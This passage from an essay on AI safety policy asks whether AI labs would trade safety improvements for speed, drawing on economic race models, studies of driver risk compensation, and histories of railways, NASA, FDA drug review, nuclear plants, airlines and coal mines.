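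Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns don't establish cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. More importantly for this question, every participant had a rival. To measure how much of the recklessness came from competition, the experiment would need a group that faced the same risks and could earn the same prize by reaching a fixed target alone.

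## Are safety improvements traded for more speed?

Better brakes let a train stop in a shorter distance, or run faster and stop in the same distance as before. A developer has a similar choice when safety work itself becomes more efficient, for instance when a new test finds faults in half the time or a cheaper training method makes a model behave more reliably. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation.

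By speeding up, developers can offset part of a safety gain, all of it, or more than all of it. If a new method would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, but developers speed up until the chance is 7%, they have offset 40% of the gain. A full offset would bring the chance back to 10%. If the chance rose above 10%, the safety method would have made accidents more likely.

### The safety-performance curve

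In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask why AI might remain just as risky after a breakthrough in safety research that every company knows about. Robert Trager and Paolo Bova developed the underlying model with Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe.

On a graph with performance along the bottom and safety up the side, a curve can show the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. It slopes downwards because a company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system. A breakthrough lifts the curve, so each level of performance becomes safer. Companies that kept the same performance would move straight up and keep the whole gain in safety. But companies now give up less safety for extra performance, so they also move right and down along the new curve. Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager on the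 web app, explains that competition can wipe out the whole safety gain in this way.

In a hypothetical contest between two firms, each firm's chance of winning is its share of their total performance. Every point of performance adds 1 percentage point to the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster, in which case the winner gets nothing. Each firm chooses about 33 points and accepts a 33% risk. At that level, one more point would raise a firm's chance of winning by about 1.5% and lower its chance of avoiding a disaster by the same proportion, so neither firm gains by going further.

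A breakthrough then halves the danger to 0.5 percentage points of risk per point of performance. Each firm now chooses 67 points, so the risk is 33% again. Customers get a better product, but the firms are no more likely to win and the technology is no safer.

A firm can fully offset a safety improvement even without a rival. A lone firm whose revenue is proportional to performance, and which loses all of it in a disaster, would accept a 50% risk of disaster both before and after the breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation also says that risk compensation can occur without competition, but that competition often makes it worse, as do weak regulation and harm that falls on other people.

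### Firms that can't go any further

The benefit remains if firms are already at a performance boundary, the level beyond which improving performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose the boundary in the example is 50 points. The table compares careful firms, which take the full danger into account, with careless firms, which act as if the danger were half as large.

| Danger per point of performance | Careful firms' performance | Careful firms' risk | Careless firms' performance | Careless firms' risk |
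|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 33 | 33% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.67 | 50 | 33% | 50 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25% | 50 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 12.5% | 50 | 12.5% |

Careless firms start at the boundary and can't go faster, so every safety improvement lowers their risk. Careful firms can still go faster, and they use the first improvement entirely for performance, so only a larger one makes them safer. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, and that only the largest are sure to help when companies are already fairly careful. This is no reason to prefer careless firms, because they are never safer than careful ones in the table.

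Frontier labs are probably not at a fixed boundary, since they keep building more capable AI models. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model also leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement moves the boundary outwards, which would bring back some risk compensation. This omission could be serious for AI, because a method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably probably also makes it more useful.

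### Can better safety methods raise the total risk?

In the model, competitors can trade safety improvements for more speed. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on two restrictive assumptions. The safety improvement must work at every level of performance, and a particular formula must determine the winner.

The invented example can produce this result if the chance of winning depends on the gap between the firms' performance instead of the ratio. Suppose that one more point always raises a firm's chance of winning by 1.5% when the two are level. Before the breakthrough, the firms choose 33 points, as they did under the old rule. Afterwards, each point adds 0.5 percentage points of risk. If performance has no upper limit, the firms add points until that 0.5 equals 1.5% of their remaining chance of avoiding a disaster. They stop at 133 points,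 where the risk is 67%, twice what it was before.

But before the breakthrough, any system above 100 points was certain to cause a disaster. The new method would have to work on systems far more capable than any that firms had been willing to build. If it failed above 50 points, the firms would stop at 50, and the risk would fall to 25%.

### How much of the gain would racing labs give back?

In the model of three racing labs, Gan also varies how much safety knowledge each month of research adds.

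| Productivity of safety research | Risk at an unchanged pace | Research share labs choose | Time to finish | Risk after labs speed up | Share of gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 16.9 months | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 15.6 months | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 14.6 months | 44% | 29% |

(The times for the middle two rows come from putting the research shares into the model's formula for arrival dates.)

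Labs therefore keep about two-thirds to three-quarters of the benefit. They speed up because one more month of delay now removes less danger. More productive research removes a larger fraction of the remaining danger each month, but less danger remains. When productivity doubles, labs hit the 95% limit on their research share, so they can't trade as much of the gain for speed as they otherwise might. The performance boundary in Trager's model has the same effect.

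The range of 26% to 34% may depend heavily on where the calibration starts. At the baseline, the value of a month at the racing pace is already close to its peak, so a large change in either direction lowers it. If safety research becomes 25% less productive, labs also speed up to the 95% limit, and the risk rises to 89%, compared with 86% at an unchanged pace. The results therefore don't establish a general law that labs give back about 30% of any safety improvement.

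Some of the effect remains even without a race. Under a common rule, a 25% improvement in safety research raises the research share from 0.06% to 0.22%. By the same formula, labs then finish in about 58 months instead of 69. The risk still falls, from 5.8% to 4.9%.

Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety lowers the risk to 53.6% but has the same side effect: labs put all of the remaining 75% into capability research. Gan doesn't report what the risk would have been if capability research had stayed at 50% of compute, but the model's equations give about 46%. By that estimate, the extra research cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the requirement would otherwise have brought. The same calculation for a 10% safety requirement gives a similar fraction.

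In the 25% case, labs leave no compute for customers and lose nothing by it in the model. A real lab needs revenue from customers, so it might have to take some of its safety compute from capability research, which would slow it down. Gan's result could therefore overstate how much labs would speed up under such a requirement.

### Safer cars and ordinary drivers

In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people hardly compensated for lower risk by making more unsafe choices. Those choices were only eight percentage points more common when the maximum risk was 10% than when it was 90%, so the average risk was about 6% instead of 50%. But the stakes were small, and there is much more evidence from cars.

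The best-known study is by Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago. In 1966 the United States issued its first car safety rules, which required seat belts and other devices. In 1975 Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of the rate without the rules, and found no benefit. He recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the rules made accidents less harmful but also led to more of them. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* describes fewer deaths among people in cars and more among pedestrians and motorcyclists. On that account, drivers kept some of the benefit while people outside the car faced more danger, which is a hazard externality.

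Other researchers soon disputed the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in time-series data, but concluded that the devices' protection appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics dispute only how much drivers compensate. The later studies make a partial offset more plausible than a full one.

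National death rates are a poor test because they can't show which drivers had the safer cars. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking. Cautious drivers were more likely to have these devices, which could make the devices look more effective than they are. After allowing for this, Winston and colleagues found that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

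That is weak evidence of a full offset. Government engineers had estimated that early airbags would make injuries 20% less likely, but the original sample contained only 32 accidents with a possible or evident injury, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. Airbags also don't prevent crashes, so if drivers with airbags had become much more reckless, they should have had more collisions. Winston and colleagues didn't detect an increase.

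### Munich taxis and anti-lock brakes

An experiment in Munich assigned taxi drivers at random to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, so that differences between cautious and reckless buyers would not skew the comparison. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The drivers with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than the others, and perhaps slightly more. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

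This looks like a full offset, and random assignment makes the evidence more convincing than a comparison of people who chose their own cars. But accidents might not fall even if drivers are no more reckless. A car that stops more quickly is easier to hit from behind, and a driver who can still steer while braking hard may swerve off the road.

American crash data showed a similar pattern. Cars with anti-lock brakes had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road, according to an earlier analysis cited by Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*. Mazzae and colleagues, who worked for or with the US road safety regulator, tested whether faster driving could explain this by measuring speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways and using nearly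 10,000 number plates to identify the cars. Average speeds were slightly higher for cars with anti-lock brakes at each site, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

NHTSA also lent people cars with recording instruments for two months, with the anti-lock brakes working in only one of those months. It found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, following distance or overtaking. Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that ordinary drivers don't take more risks when they have anti-lock brakes, although the Ohio study measured only daytime highway speeds.

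One reason may be that many drivers didn't know what anti-lock brakes did. In a national survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, 18% of drivers couldn't say whether their car had them. On a test track, people with anti-lock brakes drove faster only if they had first practised braking hard. Driving all day gives taxi drivers plenty of chances to learn what their brakes can do. A frontier lab is probably more like a taxi driver, since it designs its own safety methods and measures how well they work.

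### When the drivers are racing

Racing drivers are a closer comparison because they know their cars well and have rivals. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the main American stock car racing organisation, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*. NASCAR's cars and tracks are similar from year to year, and its races avoid most of the differences in weather, traffic and road laws that complicate studies of ordinary driving.

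Sobel and Nesbit studied NASCAR race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 and found that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). They also looked separately at five drivers with long careers. These drivers had more accidents as their cars became safer, so the change couldn't have come only from newer, more reckless drivers joining the sport.

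The offset was partial, so injuries still fell. As a rough illustration, if each crash becomes 10% less likely to injure the driver but there are 2% more crashes, injuries fall by about 8%. The extra crashes cancel about a fifth of the benefit, a somewhat smaller share than the labs give up in Gan's model.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a NASCAR rule requiring drivers to wear a head and neck restraint led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews, who didn't wear the restraint. The rule almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers. ABC News reported in *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) that nobody had died in competition in about 3,000 crashes over the previous five years, although accidents had become more common. For drivers, the benefit of this and other safety changes was much larger than the added risk from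 more accidents.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers fully offset the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Competition was fierce in both sports, so competition alone doesn't determine how much of a safety gain drivers give back.

A racing driver who takes more risk is the person most likely to get hurt, whereas an AI lab shares the danger with its rivals and the public, so it has less reason to keep a safety gain. The results for pedestrians and pit crews may be the most relevant to AI, because they suggest that a safety improvement can protect the person taking the risk while putting others in more danger. This could happen if a lab got better at preventing failures that drive away customers, and so felt confident enough to release more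 dangerous models sooner.

### Why a developer might keep some of the gain

A developer that cares about both safety and progress would normally want more of each when it has more resources. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes this argument about a "rushed reasonable developer", which takes AI risk seriously but has a competitor close behind. If progress has diminishing returns, anything that makes such a developer more powerful will lead it to spend more on safety.

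Suppose the developer can spend an extra month extending its lead or testing its model. Testing lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. With a three-month lead, another month lowers by 5 points the chance that a reckless rival overtakes the developer, so it extends its lead. With a one-year lead, another month lowers that chance by only 1 point, so it tests its model. A gain that lengthens the developer's lead therefore eventually results in some safety work.

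Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread between companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking. If every lab gets the same gain, the developer in the example is still three months ahead. More efficient safety methods are a partial exception because they also let a developer achieve more in a month of testing. If that month lowered the chance of an accident by 6 percentage points instead of 2, the developer would test even with a three-month lead.

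The argument also assumes that the developer chooses the measures that reduce danger most for the resources they take. Redwood Research thinks this often won't be true, because a company under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will choose the measures that satisfy them. This could make the offset larger or smaller. If these groups insist on a fixed amount of testing, better tests add to safety and the company can't shorten the testing. But if they insist only that a model pass a fixed standard, the company can use everything it saves to go faster.

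Customers could give a developer a reason to keep a safety improvement instead of trading it for speed, even if the developer is indifferent to safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes the AI supply chain using an economic model in which businesses that build on an AI system bear costs when it is unsafe. They will pay more for access to a safer system, so the provider profits from investing in safety. Competition among these businesses generally raises that investment, but this is different from competition among labs racing to build a better system. The result also assumes that nothing disrupts the market, which may not hold in a fast-changing industry.

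## What did earlier industries do with productivity gains?

Traffic and motor racing may be a poor guide to what whole industries do with a productivity gain, because the managers who set the pace in a company are often not the people who get hurt. For industries in general, safety researchers predict that an organisation will soon use any new capacity to do more work or to work faster. They call this the law of stretched systems.

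*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) quotes the organisational psychologist Larry Hirschhorn's law that "every system always operates at its capacity". David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, predicts in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002) that people will exploit any improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". One of his examples comes from a history of the Gulf War. Armed forces had bought equipment meant to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but commanders used it to demand more of its operators. Woods later developed the idea with Erik Hollnagel.

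Woods says the law applies when an organisation is under pressure to perform and be efficient. He also seems to have softened it. According to the notes to Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, a 2025 interview, he said that leaders rarely use a new capability to lower the workload or create a buffer. "Rarely" allows for exceptions, so this claim is easier to defend than one about "every system".

The law is about activity, so we can't use it to predict accidents. A factory that buys safer machines and then raises its output could offset all or only part of the safety gain, and both outcomes fit the law because output rises in both. To find out whether an industry gave up caution, we need to compare how much harm fell with how much the new technology alone would have reduced it.

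### Drift towards an accident

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how the stretching could end in disaster. Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured an organisation as a point moving around a space with three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third.

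In Rasmussen's model, managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the organization closer to the limit of safe operation. Safety campaigns push back, but Rasmussen thought they worked only as long as somebody kept them up.

An organisation may not notice that it is becoming less safe, because dangerous industries usually have several layers of protection. If one team skips a check, the other layers still prevent an accident, so skipping it looks harmless. Another team may be skipping a different check for the same reason. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The departments responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

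Cook and Rasmussen add a second boundary inside the accident boundary to mark how close to an accident the organisation is willing to go. This second boundary tends to creep towards the accident boundary when nothing goes wrong for a long time, and usually moves back in after a well-publicised accident.

They also describe how efficiency can use up a hospital's slack. A surgical team was about to finish an operation, but a full recovery room held up the operating theatre. One patient in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still occupied by a man waiting for a relative to take him home. The hospital had been this full for weeks. Running it this way can improve its finances by spreading fixed costs over more patients, but it leaves no spare beds when something goes wrong.

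Rasmussen's description of drift is persuasive, but the evidence for it is weaker. He drew on court reports about disasters, including those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Investigators will nearly always find warnings and shortcuts after a disaster, but they don't investigate the companies that took the same shortcuts without an accident. Chernobyl is also an odd example of drift under what Rasmussen calls an "aggressive, competitive environment", because the Soviet state ran the plant, which had no commercial rivals. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift. This shows that his account is coherent, but a simulation built on his assumptions can't show how often real companies behave this way.

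So both ideas are best treated as hypotheses. The six cases below differ in who faced the danger and in how an accident affected the organisation responsible, and these differences matter a good deal.

### Brakes and couplers on American railways

In the 1880s, American railway workers joined most freight cars by stepping between them and dropping a metal pin into a link. To stop the train, brakemen walked along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that one in nine trainmen was injured and one in 115 died in 1893.

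Automatic couplers joined cars on contact, and air brakes let the engineer slow the whole train from the locomotive. Both devices made railways more productive as well as safer. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* says railways began to install them on freight trains after 1888. But they did so slowly. Fewer than 8% of vehicles had automatic couplers in 1889, according to Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*. Usselman's *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (1984) explains that air brakes also spread much more slowly on freight trains than on passenger trains, at a pace affected by technical problems, the brakemen's organisations and federal regulation.

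Congress made both devices compulsory in 1893. Railways had until 1898 to comply, and the regulator then extended the deadline to August 1900. By 1910, 99.3% of vehicles had automatic couplers.

Railways used at least part of the gain to carry more. Traffic per worker rose by about 23% between 1890 and 1900. Freight trains grew longer, and by the 1890s those carrying fruit or livestock might run at 40 or even 50 miles an hour, according to HowStuffWorks' *Railroad Expansion*. Decades later, Time's *Air Brakes* described railways running longer and longer trains in a "desperate search for operating economies", even though the cars could crash into each other when the rear brakes took a few seconds longer to work.

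Aldrich's figures make it possible to separate the deaths that the new equipment was supposed to prevent from the rest. They give the number of American trainmen who died each year, per thousand employed:

| Cause of death | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking (falls from cars and striking overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Everything else | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
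| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

(The third row is what remains after subtracting the first two from the total.)

Between 1889 and 1901, trainmen's death rate from coupling and braking fell by 2.17 per thousand. Their death rate from all other causes at work rose by 1.00 per thousand, which cancelled 46% of the improvement, so their overall chance of dying at work fell by only 14%. Aldrich writes that risks to trainmen had fallen dramatically by 1900, which is true of coupling but not of their work as a whole.

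The American record looks worse when compared with Britain's. British railways didn't switch to automatic couplers, and coupling deaths among their trainmen fell only from 0.94 to 0.74 per thousand. But deaths from all other causes, including braking, fell by 56%, compared with 3% in the United States. Something other than coupling equipment was making British railways safer, and it was much weaker on American railways.

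The figures don't show that longer or faster trains caused the additional deaths, so it would be premature to conclude that American railways traded almost half of a safety gain for speed. The early statistics are unreliable, and business conditions changed a lot. Traffic was low in 1895, during a depression, and had recovered by 1901. Aldrich finds that safety generally got worse in booms, when companies worked their equipment to the limit and hired many inexperienced people.

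McDonald's yearly figures also make it hard to credit the law with saving a particular number of lives. Coupling deaths fell from 1.73 per thousand trainmen in 1893 to 1.13 in 1894, long before railways had to comply. They reached 0.63 in 1902, rose to 1.06 in 1904, and were 0.70 in 1908. The injury figures are more convincing because there were thousands of injuries every year. They fell from 49 per thousand trainmen in 1893 to 11 in 1908.

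The wider improvement in railway safety came later. In 1907 railways still killed nearly 12,000 passengers, workers and others, according to the publisher's description of *Death Rode the Rails* (Aldrich, 2010). The following year, a federal law made it much easier for railway workers and their families to win compensation. A death that had cost a railway perhaps $200 now cost it about $2,000. The death rate among railway employees fell steadily after 1910. Aldrich considers this kind of law far more important than the detailed equipment rules that Congress passed after 1900, most of which dealt with minor risks.

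### NASA's cheaper missions

In the 1990s, NASA tried to fly more often by using smaller spacecraft and cheaper technology, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". Howard McCurdy's book of that title (2001) describes 16 missions that together cost less than one conventional planetary mission.

Ten of the 16 missions succeeded, including Mars Pathfinder, which landed a small rover in 1997. Four of the six failures came in 1999, when NASA lost a space telescope, then the Mars Climate Orbiter, then the Mars Polar Lander and the two small probes travelling with it. The orbiter flew too close to Mars because one team's software gave the effect of the thrusters in imperial units and another team's software was written for metric ones.

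Woods cites the investigation of the orbiter's loss as an example of a stretched system. The timing also fits Cook and Rasmussen's account, because the agency had a run of successes before the bad year. But the lander and its probes flew on one spacecraft, so their failures weren't independent, and four failures are too few to establish a trend.

The main dispute is whether the programme failed at all. If NASA got ten working missions for less than the price of one, losing the other six was acceptable, since a higher failure rate can be a sensible choice when only money is at risk, not lives. The better criticism is that managers didn't know how much risk they had accepted. An independent panel chaired by Thomas Young concluded in 2000 that the two 1998 Mars projects were underfunded by at least 30%. On that view, cheaper technology did let NASA spend less, but NASA cut costs further than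 the technology allowed.

NASA had no commercial rival, and its pressure came from budgets and launch dates. Its case therefore supports the idea that organisations use efficiency gains to push harder, but doesn't show that competition makes them do it.

### Drug review against the clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs are safe and effective enough to sell. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. In 1997 Congress shortened the deadline for standard reviews to 10 months and kept a 6-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

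KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The agency had more reviewers, so it could review drugs faster without being less careful. But the deadlines removed the option of taking longer when a review turned out to be difficult.

Harvard researchers Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that the agency approved many of them "right up against the deadline", as Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008). He said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008) that these drugs were two to three times as likely as others to leave the market later for safety reasons, and two to seven times as likely to receive a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind.

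One explanation is that reviewers rushed as the deadline approached. Another is that reviewers finish the easy cases early, so the drugs still under review at the deadline are the ones with more problems. A longer review of those drugs might or might not have revealed the dangers. The study also found that manufacturers were two to seven times as likely to voluntarily discontinue drugs approved near the deadline, which Carpenter attributed to weak demand. A rushed review doesn't make a drug unpopular, so these drugs may have differed from the others to begin with, as the second explanation suggests. Data from before 1992 help separate the two explanations, because difficult drugs took longer then too, but drugs and reviewing methods also changed over those decades.

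The FDA rejected the study's conclusion. When the study appeared, the Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. FDA staff then disputed the data in a letter to the journal that had published the study. Carpenter and his co-authors stood by their result.

They didn't object to faster reviews as such. In a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, they argued that relying more on staffing and less on deadlines would be just as efficient without adding to the risk. If they are right, the new reviewers improved safety and the deadlines undid some of that improvement. An average can hide this, since a typical review might improve while those finished in the last few weeks before the deadline get worse.

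A lab with a fixed release date is in a similar position to the FDA, whether the date comes from a rival or its own managers, although the FDA has no competing regulator in the American market. AI could make most of the lab's testing faster and better, but the lab could still approve a model too early if the tests turned up something strange in the final week.

### Nuclear plants and airlines after deregulation

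Two industries faced more competition while a regulator still controlled their safety. Neither became more dangerous in the way the drift hypothesis would suggest.

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Regulated utilities could charge customers enough to cover approved costs even if a reactor stood idle for months. The new owners had to sell their power in a competitive market, so they earned nothing from an idle reactor. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and the consolidation that came with it were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down.

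Critics worried that the new owners would achieve this by skipping maintenance. Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. She found no sign that safety got worse, and on some measures it improved.

This makes sense because many safety problems stop a reactor from running. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day. If a neglected valve causes a week's unplanned shutdown, the owner loses $6.7 million in sales. The regulator can also order a plant to close, so a poor inspection record can be expensive. The new owners had more reason than the old ones to avoid both kinds of shutdown.

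It is less clear whether this extends to meltdowns. No American reactor had one in the period, so Hausman used more common events that might be early signs of danger. A company could get better at preventing faults that interrupt production while getting no better, or even worse, at preventing a disaster that nobody has seen yet. Rasmussen's theory is mostly about such disasters, so Hausman's results count only partly against it.

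In 1978, Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes. Fares fell, new airlines entered the market, and many more people flew. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its power over aircraft, maintenance and pilots.

Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly the smaller ones. This is a reason to worry about competition, because competition lowers profits. It also suggests that an efficiency gain makes an airline safer only if the airline keeps some of the money. If every airline passed its savings on to passengers through lower fares, the airlines would have little left over, like the two rivals in the patent race example.

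But the industry's overall accident rate continued to fall after 1978. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Better engines, simulators and warning systems contributed a lot to this decline, which began before deregulation. Rose's result and the long-run trend can both be true, because competition may have put pressure on weak airlines while new technology and common safety rules made all airlines safer. Nobody can observe how safe flying would have become if fares had stayed under federal control.

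Airlines also have unusually strong reasons to avoid accidents. A crash is widely reported, kills the airline's customers and destroys an expensive aircraft. Cook and Rasmussen name commercial aviation and nuclear power as industries with "high reliability" organisations, where people share an accurate picture of how close they are to an accident. They note that such organisations are usually closely regulated, and that aviation introduces new information technology very carefully.

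### Output and safety in coal mines

American coal mines around 1900 produced more coal per worker than European mines and killed a larger share of their miners. Thick seams near the surface made it cheap to leave pillars of coal to hold up the roof. Miners did a lot of blasting and worked in separate rooms, where supervisors could rarely see what they were doing. Most miners were paid by the ton, and Aldrich writes that safety often came second when it interfered with production.

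Between the early 1890s and the early 1900s, the yearly death rate in American bituminous mines, which produced most of the country's coal, rose from 2.52 to 3.53 per thousand workers. In Britain it fell from 1.61 to 1.28. American owners had little financial reason to copy the British. In surveys from about 1900, families received a payment for only about half of the workers killed in accidents, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

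Over the following decades mines became more productive and safer. The injury rate in coal mining fell from 89.9 per million hours worked in 1931 to 42.6 in 1970. Part of the improvement came from a shift to strip mining, which, like the automatic coupler, raised productivity and safety together. Machines remove the ground above the coal, so nobody has to work under a roof.

The improvement was uneven, and owners often resisted rules that might have sped it up. The economic historian Fishback found that large coal employers tried to limit safety regulation, weaken its enforcement and direct it at workers more than at managers. Disasters repeatedly changed the politics. Federal inspection began in 1941, the year after six explosions killed 276 men. The Los Angeles Times' *Shutting Down the 'Death Calendar'* describes the 1968 explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, as another turning point,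 after decades in which business lobbying had defeated broader worker-protection bills. Congress passed a much stricter mining law in 1969.

Mines may have had to choose between producing coal and improving safety, even if the long-run figures don't show it. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gautam Gowrisankaran and colleagues (2015) tested for this trade-off by studying how other mines in the same state changed after a disaster. The disaster didn't damage those mines or change their coal, but it led their owners to expect worse consequences from a future accident, for instance because inspectors and the public were paying more attention.

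In the second year after a disaster, productivity at these mines fell by about a tenth, and their accident rates fell by a larger percentage. So the mines could have operated more safely all along by giving up some output, and they did so when accidents became more expensive. This is close to what Cook and Rasmussen predict about publicised accidents. It is also probably the best evidence in the six cases of a real trade-off, because the pressure to change came from outside the mines.

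This result is consistent with decades in which safety and productivity improved together. New technology improves the tradeoff between safety and output, but at any given moment a mine can still give up some output for extra safety. An industry can therefore get safer every decade and still be less cautious than it could be.

### What made the difference?

| Case | Who bore the harm | Were accidents visible and costly to the organisation? | Did a regulator set a minimum? | Did safety and output rise together? |
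|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1889–1908 | Mostly workers | Visible, but cheap | For brakes and couplers | Partly: fewer coupling deaths, but little change in the overall death rate by 1901 |
| NASA in the 1990s | NASA and taxpayers | Yes | No outside regulator | More missions, but six of 16 failed |
| Drug review after 1992 | Patients | Often only years later, with much of the cost falling on drug makers | The FDA was itself the regulator | Faster reviews; the effect on safety is in dispute |
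| Nuclear plants after sale | Workers and people nearby | Shutdowns were; a meltdown would be, but none happened | Yes | Yes, on the available measures |
| Airlines after 1978 | Mostly passengers and crew | Yes | Yes | Yes, although less profitable airlines had more accidents |
| Coal mines | Miners | Visible, but cheap around 1900 | Weak at first, much stricter after 1969 | Over decades, but mines gave up output for safety after disasters |

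In every case, the organisations used at least part of their gains to increase output, as the law of stretched systems predicts. The law is less accurate in predicting that the whole gain will go to output. Airlines carried more passengers with fewer deaths, and nuclear plants ran for more of the year without any measured loss of safety.

The amount of competition doesn't explain the difference between the good and bad outcomes either. Airlines and the new nuclear owners faced more competition than before, while NASA and the FDA faced none in the ordinary sense. In the two best cases, an accident or even a near miss quickly costs the company money, and a regulator stops any competitor from going below a certain level of safety. Railways and coal mines around 1900 had plenty of visible accidents but didn't have to pay much for them.

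The table can't show which of these conditions matters most, because the nuclear and airline cases have both. Changes within one industry are more informative. American railways had the same kind of work and the same dangers before and after 1908, but a death became ten times as expensive for them and the death rate began to fall steadily. When early compensation laws in other industries made injuries more expensive for large firms, those firms set up safety departments. Small firms paid nearly the same insurance premium whatever their accident record, and Aldrich finds that the laws had little effect on them. Accident costs seem to change a firm's behavior only when the firm pays for its own accidents.

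Even in these comparisons, the effects of productivity gains are hard to separate from those of other changes. In 1907 Congress also limited the hours that railway employees could work, and in the following years many companies joined a national safety movement. Regulation and productivity changed together in most of these industries, sometimes because the same new equipment made a stricter rule affordable. Six cases are too few to separate the two effects, and these six aren't a random sample. Historians and economists tend to study industries that had famous disasters or abrupt changes in the law, and all six come from that group. An industry that used its gains for caution without drawing attention would have been less likely to be studied.

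AI developers resemble different rows of the table for different kinds of harm. Everyday failures that drive customers away are most like those of airlines. Harm that appears only after months of use is more like a drug's side effects. A catastrophe that would hurt everybody is closest to a nuclear meltdown, the part of the nuclear record on which Hausman's data provide the least evidence.

The industries that improved also had time to learn from accidents they survived. McDonald counts 30 years between the start of the movement for railway safety laws and the first partial enforcement of the 1893 act. In 1997, Rasmussen noted that American regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to write detailed safety rules, which he already thought was too slow for industries whose technology kept changing.

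## How do companies outside the AI labs spend the time AI saves?

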